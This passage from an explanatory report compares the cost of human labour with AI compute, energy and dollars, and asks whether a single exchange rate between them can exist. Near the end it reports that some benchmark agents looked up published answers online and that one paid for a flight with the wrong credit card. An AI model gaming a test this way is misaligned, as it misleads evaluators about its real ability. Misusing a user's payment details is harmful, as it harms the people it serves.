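TasteVal measures only the first arrangement, with one GPU and one experiment at a time. A compute multiplier of 2 means that a model needs half the time on the same GPU, not that it could finish in the same time with half as many GPUs.

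The same issue affects comparisons between studies. One hour with the 32 GPUs that METR gave its NanoGPT agents counts as 32 GPU-hours but allows only an hour for learning from results, so an evaluator can't combine those GPU-hours with TasteVal's as though they were the same resource. Jaffe and Sherburn think a multiplier for parallel compute would probably grow faster than their serial one, but they haven't measured it.

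### Value and time saved per joule

Zeinali and colleagues ran five openly available models themselves to measure the energy used by the GPUs, CPUs and memory. The agents attempted 220 GDPval tasks. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared each result with an expert's work without knowing which was which.

The two measures are net value per joule and time saving per joule:

NVJ = Σ(*Y*<sub>i</sub>*H*<sub>i</sub>*W*<sub>i</sub> − *C*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ*E*<sub>i</sub>

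TSJ = Σ*Y*<sub>i</sub>(*H*<sub>i</sub> − *L*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ*E*<sub>i</sub>

For task *i*, *Y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the AI's work is at least as good as the expert's and 0 if it is worse. *H*<sub>i</sub> and *L*<sub>i</sub> are the hours the expert works and the AI runs, and *W*<sub>i</sub> is the hourly wage. *C*<sub>i</sub> and *E*<sub>i</sub> are the cost and energy of the AI's run. A failed run adds cost and energy but no value. The study weights occupations by their share of the economy and reports energy in megajoules (1 MJ is 0.28 kilowatt-hours).

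| Average per task | GLM 5.2 | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $74.19 | $39.73 | $41.38 |
| Cost of the run | $1.92 | $1.98 | $0.86 |
| Running time | 22.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| Energy | 0.430 MJ | 0.137 MJ | 0.097 MJ |
| Net value per dollar of AI cost | $37.69 | $19.09 | $47.38 |
| Net value per megajoule | $168 | $276 | $418 |

GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B cost almost the same and take almost the same time, but GPT-OSS uses 68% less energy. GPT-OSS is better value per joule, even though GLM is better value per dollar. A rented server costs the same per hour whether its chips are busy or idle, so its price doesn't reflect how much power a model draws. Part of the energy gap may come from the hardware, because GLM ran on eight H200 GPUs and GPT-OSS on eight H100s.

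Energy, money and GPU-hours can rise by different amounts, as an experiment with one model, Qwen3.6-27B, shows. Running it on eight H100s instead of one cut the average running time by 22% but used 3.24 times as much energy, and the value of the work rose by only 5%. The GPUs had to exchange data and wait for one another, and extra GPUs couldn't speed up steps such as running tools one after another. If the servers' total running time also fell by 22%, the eight GPUs used about 6.2 times as many GPU-hours as the single GPU. The estimated cost was 5.8 times as high, although the prices for one and eight GPUs came from different providers.

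GPU-hours on different chips aren't equivalent either. Zeinali and colleagues ran the same model on one GPU at a time and measured a net value of $536 per megajoule on Nvidia's B200, $402 on the H100 and $124 on AMD's MI350X.

Choosing the system with the highest value per joule can also rule out worthwhile work. Letting GLM attempt each task four times raises the average value from $74.19 to $93.42 and the cost from $1.92 to $7.92. Net value rises by about $13, but net value per megajoule falls from $168 to $49 because energy use roughly quadruples. An employer with enough electricity would still benefit from the extra attempts if it could identify a successful one cheaply.

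The scores are also uncertain. The AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 GLM results. Each server handled up to 20 tasks at once, so the researchers had to divide its energy among them. Dividing it equally, instead of by how long each task ran, changed the rank of nine of the 13 occupation groups on time saved per joule.

### When the expert also used AI

Zeinali and colleagues repeated the comparison using experts who had worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. GLM's runs, costs and energy stayed the same, but its net value per joule fell by 70% and its time saving per joule by 65%.

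There were two causes. GLM matched the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work. The assisted experts also took less time, so matching their work saved less labour. The table shows the effect of each cause on net value per megajoule separately.

| GLM's work compared with | Valued at unaided expert's time | Valued at assisted expert's time |
|---|---|---|
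| Unaided expert's work | $168 | $85 |
| Assisted expert's work | $69 | $50 |

Changing only the standard of work lowers the figure from $168 to $69, and changing only the expert's time lowers it to $85. The higher standard accounts for about 57% of the total fall, averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made. Different people produced the assisted and unaided work, so some of the difference may come from their abilities rather than the AI tools.

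For an employer whose staff already use AI, the $50 figure is closer to what GLM would add. It corresponds to about $23 of work per task, down from $74, for a run that costs $1.92. On the tasks where GLM succeeded, it still took 84% less time than the assisted expert.

The advantage is much less reliable, however. When the researchers counted only tasks on which GLM matched the assisted expert in at least three of four runs, the average value was $7.71, slightly less than the $7.92 that the four runs cost. The energy figures also leave out the electricity that Claude used to help the experts, so they can't be used to compare the total energy use of an assisted expert and an autonomous agent.

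### Emissions from writing a page

Researchers have also compared people and AI systems by their emissions. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) concluded that AI systems emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per page of text than human writers. They used early versions of ChatGPT and the language model BLOOM, so their figures don't describe current agents.

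Tomlinson and colleagues based a human writer's emissions on the average US resident's 15 tonnes a year, or about 1.7 kg an hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, or about 1,400 g of emissions. They estimated 2.2 g for a ChatGPT query, of which 1.84 g was a share of the emissions from training. They calculated that share by assuming that OpenAI retrained the model from scratch every month.

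The Tom's Hardware news report *AI-Driven Creators Are Better For The Environment Than Humans, Says New Study* raised the main objection, which is that people have a carbon footprint whether or not they write the page. A writer who hands the job to ChatGPT still heats a home, eats and travels. The switch avoids at most the 27 g that Tomlinson and colleagues attribute to the writer's laptop, and it avoids nothing if the writer uses the laptop for something else. In that case, the query adds 2.2 g. A blog post from the International Society for Industrial Ecology, *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, also criticised the study's method.

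*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) defends counting all of a person's environmental impact during working hours. It argues that the employer should take responsibility for this impact because it rents part of the person's life and pays a wage that supports that whole life, not only the energy used for typing.

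This is a reasonable way to divide existing emissions among employers, but it doesn't show what would change if an AI system did the work. If an employer stops hiring a writer, the wage is a real saving in an equal-dollar comparison, but most of the writer's emissions continue.

The result also depends heavily on which human activities the evaluator includes. For a 500-word page, Ren and colleagues estimated that a US resident uses 44 times as much energy as the model Llama-3-70B if only household electricity counts, and about 860 times as much if all energy use counts. For a resident of India, the ratio for household electricity is 3.4. The page and the model are the same in each case, so these differences don't reflect how efficiently anyone writes.

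Agents also use far more energy than a chatbot that writes one page. GLM 5.2 used an average of 0.43 MJ per task in the study by Zeinali and colleagues. The median expert time for those tasks was 2.34 hours. In that time, a laptop would use 0.25 MJ at 30 watts, or 0.63 MJ at the 75 watts that Tomlinson and colleagues assumed. If we count only the laptop's energy for the human, neither side clearly uses less.

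Estimating the effect on total emissions requires a model of what people and companies do with the time and money they save. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) does this with an adapted version of DICE, a model that links the economy to the climate. It projects that AI will increase emissions overall unless climate policy becomes stricter. Total emissions can rise even if an AI system emits less than a person on a particular task, because people can end up doing more of the work when it becomes cheaper.

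### What GPU-hours and joules leave out

GPU-hours leave out most of the cost of human research. In TasteVal, the $100 of GPU time in a full run is about 35% of the cost of an average Opus 5.5 run and 1% of the cost of an average expert run. The rest is mainly tokens for the AI and the expert's time for the human. GPU-hours are useful for comparing how well each side uses a limited supply of experiments, but not for determining which is cheaper. They are of little use for work that needs almost no experiments, such as writing a report.

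Energy also leaves out most of the AI system's cost. GLM's 0.43 MJ would cost less than two cents at a hypothetical 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 1% of the run's $1.92 price. The rest of the price includes the hardware and the provider's other costs. Joules are therefore a poor substitute for dollars unless electricity is scarce.

The figure is incomplete even as a measure of energy. Zeinali and colleagues leave out cooling and other building overheads, for which Ren and colleagues added 17% in their own estimate. The measurements also exclude the energy needed to make the chips and train the model.

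Neither GPU-hours nor energy includes the human work left after the AI finishes. GLM saved an average of 1.64 hours (98 minutes) per task, not counting the time needed to check its output. A 109-minute review, the average in GDPval, would take longer than the time saved, however little energy the agent used.

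## Can there be one exchange rate between human labour and AI compute?

With a single exchange rate, an employer could convert human spending into AI spending without testing the agent on each new job. In the earlier example of a person and an agent speeding up a program, a dollar spent on the agent replaced $5, $1 or 50 cents of human spending, depending on the target. So even for one person, one agent and one task, there is no single rate unless the person's and the agent's score curves have the same shape.

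### The condition for a single rate

Suppose a dollar spent on the agent always achieves as much as *k* dollars spent on the person. The exchange rate is then 1/*k* dollars of AI spending per dollar of human spending, and for every score *s* that the agent can reach,

*s*<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*s*) = *k* · *s*<sub>A</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*s*)

This holds at every score only if the agent's curve is the human curve with the spending rescaled:

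*s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) = *s*<sub>H</sub>(*kx*)

The proof assumes that both curves rise continuously, so that each score has exactly one cost. If any amount *x* is spent on the agent, it reaches the score *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*). By the first equation, the person needs *kx* dollars to reach that score, so *s*<sub>H</sub>(*kx*) = *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*). Conversely, if the second equation is true, the person always needs *kx* dollars to match what the agent does with *x*, so the ratio of their costs is *k* at every score.

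For example, suppose a budget of *x* gives the person a percentage improvement of √*x*/100 and the agent √*x*/50. Since √*x*/50 equals √(4*x*)/100, the person needs four times the agent's budget to match it, so *k* is 4 at every score. At equal budgets, the agent's improvement is only twice the person's.

On a chart of score against spending with a logarithmic spending axis, multiplying spending by *k* shifts a curve sideways by a fixed distance. An evaluator can therefore test for a single exchange rate by sliding the human curve sideways to see whether it lines up with the AI curve. If it doesn't, the rate depends on the score.

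### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Curves usually fail this test because returns diminish at different speeds. If spending *x* raises the person's score as *x*<sup>*a*</sup> and the agent's as *x*<sup>*b*</sup>, then at a target score *s*, each AI dollar replaces an amount of human spending proportional to *s*<sup>1/*a* − 1/*b*</sup>. This rate is constant only when *a* and *b* are equal. In the earlier example, *a* was 1 and *b* was one half, so the rate halved each time the target doubled.

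A ceiling on the agent's score also rules out a single exchange rate. In the apple-picking example, the agent could reach only 30% of the apples, but among those it picked ten times as many per dollar as a human.

| Share of apples picked | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Human dollars replaced per AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $405 | $1,054 | 2.6 |
| 20% | $1,099 | $2,231 | 2.0 |
| 29% | $3,401 | $3,425 | 1.0 |
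| 29.9% | $5,704 | $3,552 | 0.6 |
| 31% | Out of reach | $3,711 | None |

An evaluator who measured the exchange rate at a 10% target and used it to price a 31% target would budget about $1,430 for the agent, but the agent couldn't reach 31% with any budget.

### Average and marginal rates

The rates so far are averages, calculated by dividing the person's total cost by the agent's. The marginal rate is the human spending that the next AI dollar replaces. In the square-root example, spending *x* dollars on the agent replaces 50√*x* dollars of human work, so the average rate is 50/√*x* and the marginal rate is 25/√*x*.

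| AI spending | Human spending replaced | Average rate | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $500 | 5 | 2.5 |
| $625 | $1,250 | 2 | 1 |
| $2,500 | $2,500 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average rate shows whether to give a whole job to the agent or the person. The point at which to switch spending from the agent to the person, here $625, depends on the marginal rate.

The average and marginal rates are equal at every budget only under the rescaling condition. The marginal rate is the average rate multiplied by the agent's elasticity and divided by the person's. If 1% more spending raises the agent's score by 0.2% and the person's by 0.8%, the next dollar spent on the agent replaces only a quarter as much human work as the average dollar did.

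The gap was larger on the NanoGPT speedrun. After using $3,300, Claude Opus 4.8 had achieved an improvement of about 1.3%, which would also have cost $3,300 in human spending by METR's main estimate. Its final improvement was about 1.5%. If it used its full $10,000, the last $6,700 replaced less than ten cents of human work per dollar.

### One task and a mix of tasks

Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for agents, and vice versa. In a hypothetical benchmark of three tasks, people and agents need the following amounts of labour and compute, respectively.

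| Task | Person | Agent | Human dollars replaced per AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a confusing web form | $10 | $100 | 0.1 |
| Fixing a fault in a program | $100 | $10 | 10 |
| Extracting figures from 500 reports | $1,000 | $1 | 1,000 |

The person completes one task with a budget of $10 per task, two with $100 and three with $1,000. The agent completes one with $1, two with $10 and three with $100. The benchmark scores therefore satisfy the rescaling condition exactly, with *k* equal to 10, but that rate is wrong by a factor of 100 for two of the three tasks.

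The total costs, $1,110 and $111, also have a ratio of 10. But for an employer with no reports to process, both totals are $110 and the ratio is 1. A rate for a mix of tasks depends on how often each task occurs, so it applies only to buyers with a similar mix.

### Brain-equivalent computing

Some researchers have tried to find a general rate by estimating how much computing the human brain does. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this approach to forecast when AI could do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. It measures computing in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs per second.

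They estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS. An Nvidia H100 GPU delivers about 10<sup>15</sup> useful FLOPS, and they assume an optimistic price of $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain would take 100,000 to a million GPUs and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* gives a range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders summarize as 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>. They argue for the top of that range because predicting the activity of one real neuron took about 1,000 artificial ones in an experiment they cite, and because a neuron computes continuously, not only when it fires. They estimate that correcting for both raises the lower figures about 100,000-fold.

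Counts of "digital workers" use the same arithmetic, dividing the available computing capacity by the amount one worker needs. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) puts the economy's peak computing capacity at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS and the brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. He doesn't give a number of workers, but dividing the first figure by the second would produce one.

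| Assumed computing of one brain | Cost per hour on H100s | Brains that 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS could match |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS | $2.50 | 1,000,000 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS | $25 | 100,000 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS | $2,500 | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS | $250,000 | 10 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS | $2.5 million | 1 |

The capacity figure is a 2023 estimate. Capacity will have grown since then, but a larger total would multiply every count equally, so the millionfold spread would remain.

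A better estimate of the brain's computing power still wouldn't give an exchange rate between human work and AI compute. To get a single rate, the evaluator has to assume that an AI system needs as much computing as a brain and that an hour of this computing replaces an hour of any work. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of a brain's computing to do almost instantly the long multiplication that would take a person an hour, but it can't do any of a plumber's work.

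Agents' actual costs also contradict the assumption. Most of the successful software runs that Kwa and colleagues priced cost less than $14 per hour of human work, at least 17,000 times less than $250,000. This doesn't refute the forecast, which concerns AI that can do nearly all jobs, including physical ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also allow for a wide range of costs, giving an 80% chance that AI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much, or $25 to $2.5 billion an hour at their 2023 prices.

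Counting digital workers requires further assumptions about how the computers are used. A machine that runs all week runs for 168 hours, so it counts as one worker if the evaluator compares it with a person hour for hour, but as 4.2 workers if the evaluator compares its weekly total with a 40-hour week. Adding up copies also assumes that the work can be divided among them.

Replacing the brain estimate with measured token use removes much of the uncertainty, but the number of digital workers still depends on the task and budget. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models needed 1.3 million tokens per hour of human work with a small budget and 3.6 million with a large one. With the same models and hardware, a hypothetical data centre that processes a trillion tokens an hour would therefore contain about 770,000 digital workers by the first figure and 280,000 by the second.

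### The AI Workload Unit

Sharma, Bidollahkhani and Kunkel (2025), in *AI Work Quantization Model*, propose a unit for measuring and possibly taxing the work of AI systems. They equate one AI Workload Unit with 12 to 14 hours of human labour. To calculate a machine's workload, they add up the speeds of its processor, memory, GPU and storage, put the total *R* on a logarithmic scale, and divide by the running time in seconds, *T*:

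Workload = log(1 + *R*) / (*T* · log(1 + 10<sup>18</sup>))

One person sorted 100 images of handwritten digits in 67 seconds, or 0.01861 hours. The paper compares this time with the workloads of three machines. Dividing the person's hours by each workload gives how many human hours one unit of that workload would represent.

| Machine | Running time | Workload | Human-hours per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
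| Slowest | 600 seconds | 0.000154 | 121 |
| Middle | 400 seconds | 0.000312 | 60 |
| Fastest | 250 seconds | 0.000579 | 32 |

None of these results is close to 12 to 14 hours, and the paper doesn't show where that figure comes from. One person's time on one simple task would also be too little evidence for a general rate.

A more basic problem is that the unit can't have a fixed value in human hours. It measures speed, because it is divided by time. A machine that takes twice as long to do the same job scores half as many units, although it has replaced the same human labour. The logarithm also means that units can't be added together. Doubling every component of the slowest machine would raise its workload by only 18% if the running time stayed the same.

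### Valuing labour by the compute that replaces it

Economists can define an exchange rate without assuming that computers work like brains. Restrepo models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. For each kind of work *ω*, the total amount done is

*X*(*ω*) = *L*(*ω*) + *Q*(*ω*) / *α*(*ω*)

Here *L* is human labour, *Q* is compute, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts. An economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but it can keep growing without more bottleneck work only if that work becomes ever more valuable.

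Compute eventually performs all bottleneck work in the model, because a fixed supply of human labour would otherwise hold back growth. People can still do some of it, and each person who does frees the compute that would have replaced them. In a competitive market, their wage is the value of that compute:

*W* = *A* · *α*

*A* is the price of a unit of compute. A person who can do several kinds of work is paid according to the one that takes the most compute to replace. Suppose it takes 20 GPU-hours to replace an hour of an accountant's auditing and two to replace an hour of bookkeeping. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the accountant does audits and earns $50 an hour. If the price of a GPU-hour fell to $1.25, the wage would fall to $25. It would also fall to $25 if the price stayed the same but a better program needed only ten GPU-hours to replace an hour of auditing.

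People who do only the supplementary work that AI leaves to them earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute. If they earned more, automating their work would be cheaper.

In the long run of Restrepo's model, *A* and *α* settle at constant values, so wages do too, and almost all income comes from the growing stock of compute. Neither *A* nor *α* is constant now. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a labour value calculated with the formula would soon be out of date. The formula also doesn't explain today's wages, because it describes an economy where compute already does all the bottleneck work.

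Even in the long run, the model has a different *α* for each kind of work rather than one rate for all labour. It also assumes that each rate is constant, so doubling *Q* always doubles the labour replaced, without diminishing returns or a ceiling. This assumption is the rescaling condition in another form. Because the model assumes these rates, it shows what would follow from them but isn't evidence that they exist.

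In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether compute can replace all work at any price. For example, people watch sport partly because the athletes are human, so a machine that runs faster isn't a substitute. Restrepo answers similar objections, such as the need for a human touch in therapy, by arguing that enough compute could make up for its absence, which would appear as a high *α*. That may be plausible for medical advice, but it is hard to see how more compute could make up for an athlete not being human.

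The reply also argues that the compute needed differs greatly between fields, and that many tasks still cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision that estimated people would remain cheaper than AI for decades on some tasks it could already do, even if automation costs halved every year. That estimate predates current general-purpose models, so the delay may be much shorter now. But a task can be possible to automate long before its *α* is low enough to make automation worthwhile.

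### When a mixture costs less

Using both people and AI can cost less than using either alone, but an exchange rate only compares them as alternatives. In the three-task benchmark, giving the web form to the person and the other two tasks to the agent costs $21. The person alone would cost $1,110 and the agent alone $111. A buyer who applied the overall rate of 10 to every task would give all three to the agent and pay about five times as much as necessary.

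The same can happen within one task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree. Raising an AI system's accuracy takes more data, more training and larger models, and each further gain costs more than the last. A firm should stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. For a hypothetical task that costs $200 with human labour alone, the costs might be as follows.

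| Share of the work done by AI | AI cost | Remaining labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 60% | $5 | $80 | $85 |
| 90% | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 99% | $150 | $2 | $152 |
| All | $500 | $0 | $500 |

Moving from 90% to 99% costs an extra $130 and saves $18 of labour. The cheapest arrangement is therefore to leave a tenth of the work to the person, even though the AI system could do all of it.

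Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 computer vision tasks in 263 US occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to determine how accurate the work must be. They found that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The share rises sharply if many firms use the same system, because they divide the fixed cost of developing it. The exchange rate between labour and AI therefore depends on how many firms share a system as well as on the technology.

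These results come from a cost model, not from firms that tried each option. The researchers estimated AI costs from fine-tuning experiments and calculated the labour savings based on how much a more accurate system would reduce the worker's uncertainty. An employer who uses a general-purpose model without further training avoids much of the development cost, so the best share could be quite different.

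*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software teams over two years. The costs include salaries, tokens and the damage from faults that reach users. In 432 scenarios, a search program looks for the cheapest mixture of developers and agents that can keep up with the demand for new features. The comparison with developer-only teams leaves out the scenarios with the highest demand, because no such team could meet it.

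| Assumed agents | Mixed team cheaper | Median cost of human team ÷ mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | 98.8% of scenarios | 6.13 |
| Medium capability | 87.7% | 3.35 |
| Low capability | 55.6% | 1.11 |
| Low capability at very high prices | 44.4% | 0.93 |
| All | 71.6% | 1.93 |

Herbold doesn't test agents working alone, and every mixed team includes at least a quarter of a developer's working time. The results therefore suggest that adding capable agents often saves money, but they aren't evidence that keeping the developers saves money. Many inputs are also optimistic assumptions. For example, the agents' fault rates come from their failures on a coding benchmark. Herbold also hasn't yet checked the simulation against real projects.

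The best split between spending on agents and developers varied widely. The median team spent 32 cents on agents for each dollar spent on developers, but some teams with extreme workloads spent over 100 times as much on agents as on people. Herbold compares this with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that an engineer who earns $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Half of salary is fairly close to the median, but no fixed share suits every project. The teams that spent the most on agents relative to developers had the overpriced agents, so high token spending isn't evidence that agents are replacing much labour.

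The agents' capability also changed the work left to people. Developers typically spent 88–90% of their coding time fixing faults when the agents had medium or high capability, compared with half when the agents were weak. An hour of developer time therefore goes to different work in different teams, so an exchange rate measured in one team may not apply to another.

### Using a local rate

A measured exchange rate is still useful for work similar to the work it was measured on. A company that has used an agent to speed up 200 slow programs can estimate what the next 50 will cost, if the programs, the required quality and the budget per task are similar. It can also compare two agents on those programs. But it can't use the rate to price the design of a new program, or to predict what the agent would achieve with ten times the budget.

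How quickly the rate goes out of date depends on what makes up the agent's cost. In the earlier example, a finished job cost $600 with a programmer and $129 with the agent, including review, repairs and set-up, for a rate of about 4.7. If token prices fell tenfold, the agent's cost would fall only to about $125 and the rate would rise to 4.8. If automatic tests made review and repairs unnecessary and set-up were already paid for, the agent would cost $4 per job: $3.90 for tokens and 10 cents for the machine that runs the program. The same fall in token prices would then cut the cost to 49 cents and raise the rate from 150 to about 1,200. A company that still pays for review and repairs mainly needs to measure the rate again when review becomes faster or the agent makes fewer mistakes, while a company that pays almost entirely for tokens needs to do so whenever token prices change.

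## Which comparison supports which claim, and what should be reported?

A company that measures a cost ratio on one kind of job learns whether an agent is cheaper at that job. To claim that the agent would also meet a deadline, replace its staff or be twice as capable next year, the company needs a different comparison for each claim.

### Six claims and what would refute them

| Claim about the AI system | Hold equal | Result that would refute the claim |
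|---|---|---|
| It can do the task at all | The task, the pass mark and the permitted tools | No success by the point where more spending stops helping |
| It can do the task before a deadline | Elapsed time, from the request to a usable result | The usable result arrives too late |
| It does the task more cheaply | The quality of the finished work | A full cost per success no lower than the person's |
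| It is worth substituting for staff | The mix and amount of work, and the standard required | Staff with their current tools, or staff and AI together, cost no more |
| It speeds up research | The researchers' skill, their hours and their experiment compute | Researchers without the AI progress just as fast |
| It is improving at this rate | The tasks, human baseline, scoring and rule for setting budgets | A clearly different rate when someone repeats the measurement |

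One genuine success shows that a system can do a task, whatever the attempt cost. Failure is harder to interpret, because another attempt or a larger budget may succeed, as with GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems. Failure is evidence that the system can't do the task only once more attempts or a larger budget no longer raise the score, and even then the evidence applies only to that model and set-up.

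To support a claim about meeting a deadline, an evaluation should measure the time until someone has a result they can use. An agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs half an hour of review misses a 45-minute deadline. The human and the AI don't need equal budgets for this comparison. OpenAI's result in the 2025 ICPC programming final is good evidence that its system could meet a five-hour deadline, but not that it was cheaper than a team of students, because OpenAI didn't publish the cost.

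A claim about cost has to compare work of equal quality, because a cheap report saves no money if nobody can use it. An equal-dollar comparison only partly supports such a claim. If an agent does at least as well as a person when each has $500, it can match the person's result for $500 or less, but the comparison doesn't show how much less. Measuring the saving requires the full cost per success on each side. In GDPval, GPT-5's cost advantage fell from 474 times to 1.18 times after including the cost of experts reviewing and redoing its work.

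Claiming that an agent can replace staff is stronger than claiming that it costs less on one task, because the agent has to compete with staff who already use AI tools. The value of GLM 5.2's work fell by more than two-thirds in that comparison. The employer also has to account for work the agent can't do and damage from its mistakes.

The best test of whether AI speeds up research is the experiment described earlier, in which similar researchers work with and without AI. Both groups need the same number of GPUs, or the extra hardware may explain the difference. Speeding up one part of the work speeds up the whole project by less. If experiments take 40% of a project's time and an AI system halves that time, the project takes 80% as long, so research is 1.25 times as fast.

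The measured rate of improvement depends on how budgets are set. AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with the larger of two token budgets. Using equal dollars instead of equal tokens also changes what the trend measures. If token prices halve in a year, $100 buys twice as many tokens, so the equal-dollar trend reflects both better models and lower prices. Either trend can be useful, but others can't check a doubling time unless the evaluator also reports the budget rule.

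### Definitions that contain a cost

Some definitions of advanced AI already include a cost comparison. For example, surveys of AI researchers have asked when machines will do tasks better and more cheaply than people. A system wouldn't meet that standard if it did every task better but at twice the cost, or if it did slightly worse work for a hundredth of the price, even though the cheaper system could replace many workers.

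Other definitions treat cost differently. Restrepo's definition of artificial general intelligence requires only that each kind of work can be done with a finite amount of compute, so a system that meets it could be extremely expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a price of $25 an hour. An AI system could therefore meet Restrepo's definition years before theirs.

A cost term matters more when safety measures depend on it. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets capability levels at which the company plans stronger protections for its models. A model reaches the research-automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Google recommends the strictest security in the document for such models, because an attacker who stole one could use it to develop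 much more powerful AI.

Google doesn't define these costs, and the glossary has no entry for them. "Approximately comparable" could mean within 10% or within a factor of two. "All-inclusive" suggests that experiment compute counts, and including it can change whether the costs are comparable. Suppose a team costs $3 million a year in pay and $20 million in experiments, and an AI system needs $9 million of inference to do the same work with the same experiments. The AI's labour costs three times as much as the team's, but its total cost is only 26% higher, at $29 million compared with $23 million.

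The definition also leaves open whether to compare costs per project or per month. If the AI finished a team's year of work in one month for the same total cost, it would cost the same per project but twelve times as much per month. Research that fast could be worth several times the team's cost, so a company might automate it well before costs were comparable. Falling prices would shorten the time between the two. If inference makes up most of the cost and becomes five to ten times cheaper each year, a system that costs ten times too much would meet the definition in 12 to 17 months.

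Google's separate acceleration level doesn't include cost in its definition. A model reaches this level when Google has used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. An expensive model can therefore qualify if Google uses it anyway, but only after progress has accelerated. Google doesn't give a number for "substantially" or specify the historical period. It may judge both levels partly from records of its own progress, which could show costs that a benchmark misses.

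### Plotting scores against cost

A definition that includes cost can be tested only if evaluators report costs alongside scores. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that agent evaluations should always control for cost, because calling a model repeatedly can raise an agent's score without any improvement in the agent's design. They compared three published agents with simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One strategy called a model up to five times, making its output more random each time the code failed a test. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from the best published agent's, and one of the three agents cost over 50 times as much as this strategy.

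Kapoor and colleagues recommended measuring cost in dollars only for some purposes. Dollar cost is the right measure for a buyer, but researchers who want to know whether a training method works should avoid it, because prices change and large providers may have lower costs.

A benchmark's dollar cost can still mislead a buyer if the test is unlike the real work. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, a model reads a whole novel once and then answers all the questions together. In this setup, a system that looks up only the relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. When users ask their questions one at a time, the lookup system costs less than a twentieth as much.

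The same research group later built a public leaderboard on these principles. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. For each benchmark, it plots accuracy against dollars and against tokens and marks the frontier, the best accuracy available at each level of spending.

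On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark in nine. More reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The software around the model also had a large effect on cost. On one web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one set of tools cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

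The choice of unit changed which models looked efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars. Its tokens cost 7.5 to 12 times as much as GPT-5's. These are 2025 models and prices, so the rankings are out of date, but the same problem can arise with any pair of models whose token prices differ.

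The leaderboard compares AI systems with one another. An evaluator could add people to the same charts by plotting their success rate against their full cost. But the charts couldn't support a claim about deadlines. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the recorded times may not represent ordinary use, because they ran so many tasks at once that providers' usage limits may have slowed the agents.

They also used a language model to search the agents' logs. On one benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had found the published answer online. In other cases, an agent used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Web benchmarks typically score an agent zero whether it leaks a user's card details or gives no answer. An employer deciding whether to replace staff would have to assign very different costs to those two failures.

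### Curves, budgets and official guidance

AISI recommends reporting the whole score curve instead of a single point, along with how reliably the model succeeds and which tasks it can solve at each budget. It is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops helping a model solve harder tasks. Evaluators could then tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little compute.

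Such a minimum would probably have to rise over time, because newer models gain more from large budgets. A comparison with people also needs a minimum for the human participants, so that they don't have to stop while still making progress.

METR advises telling both people and agents their budget and scoring rule. This advice is harder to follow when a score curve comes from one long run, because the participant planned only for the final budget. So a report should give the budget each side expected as well as the budgets at which the evaluator compared them.

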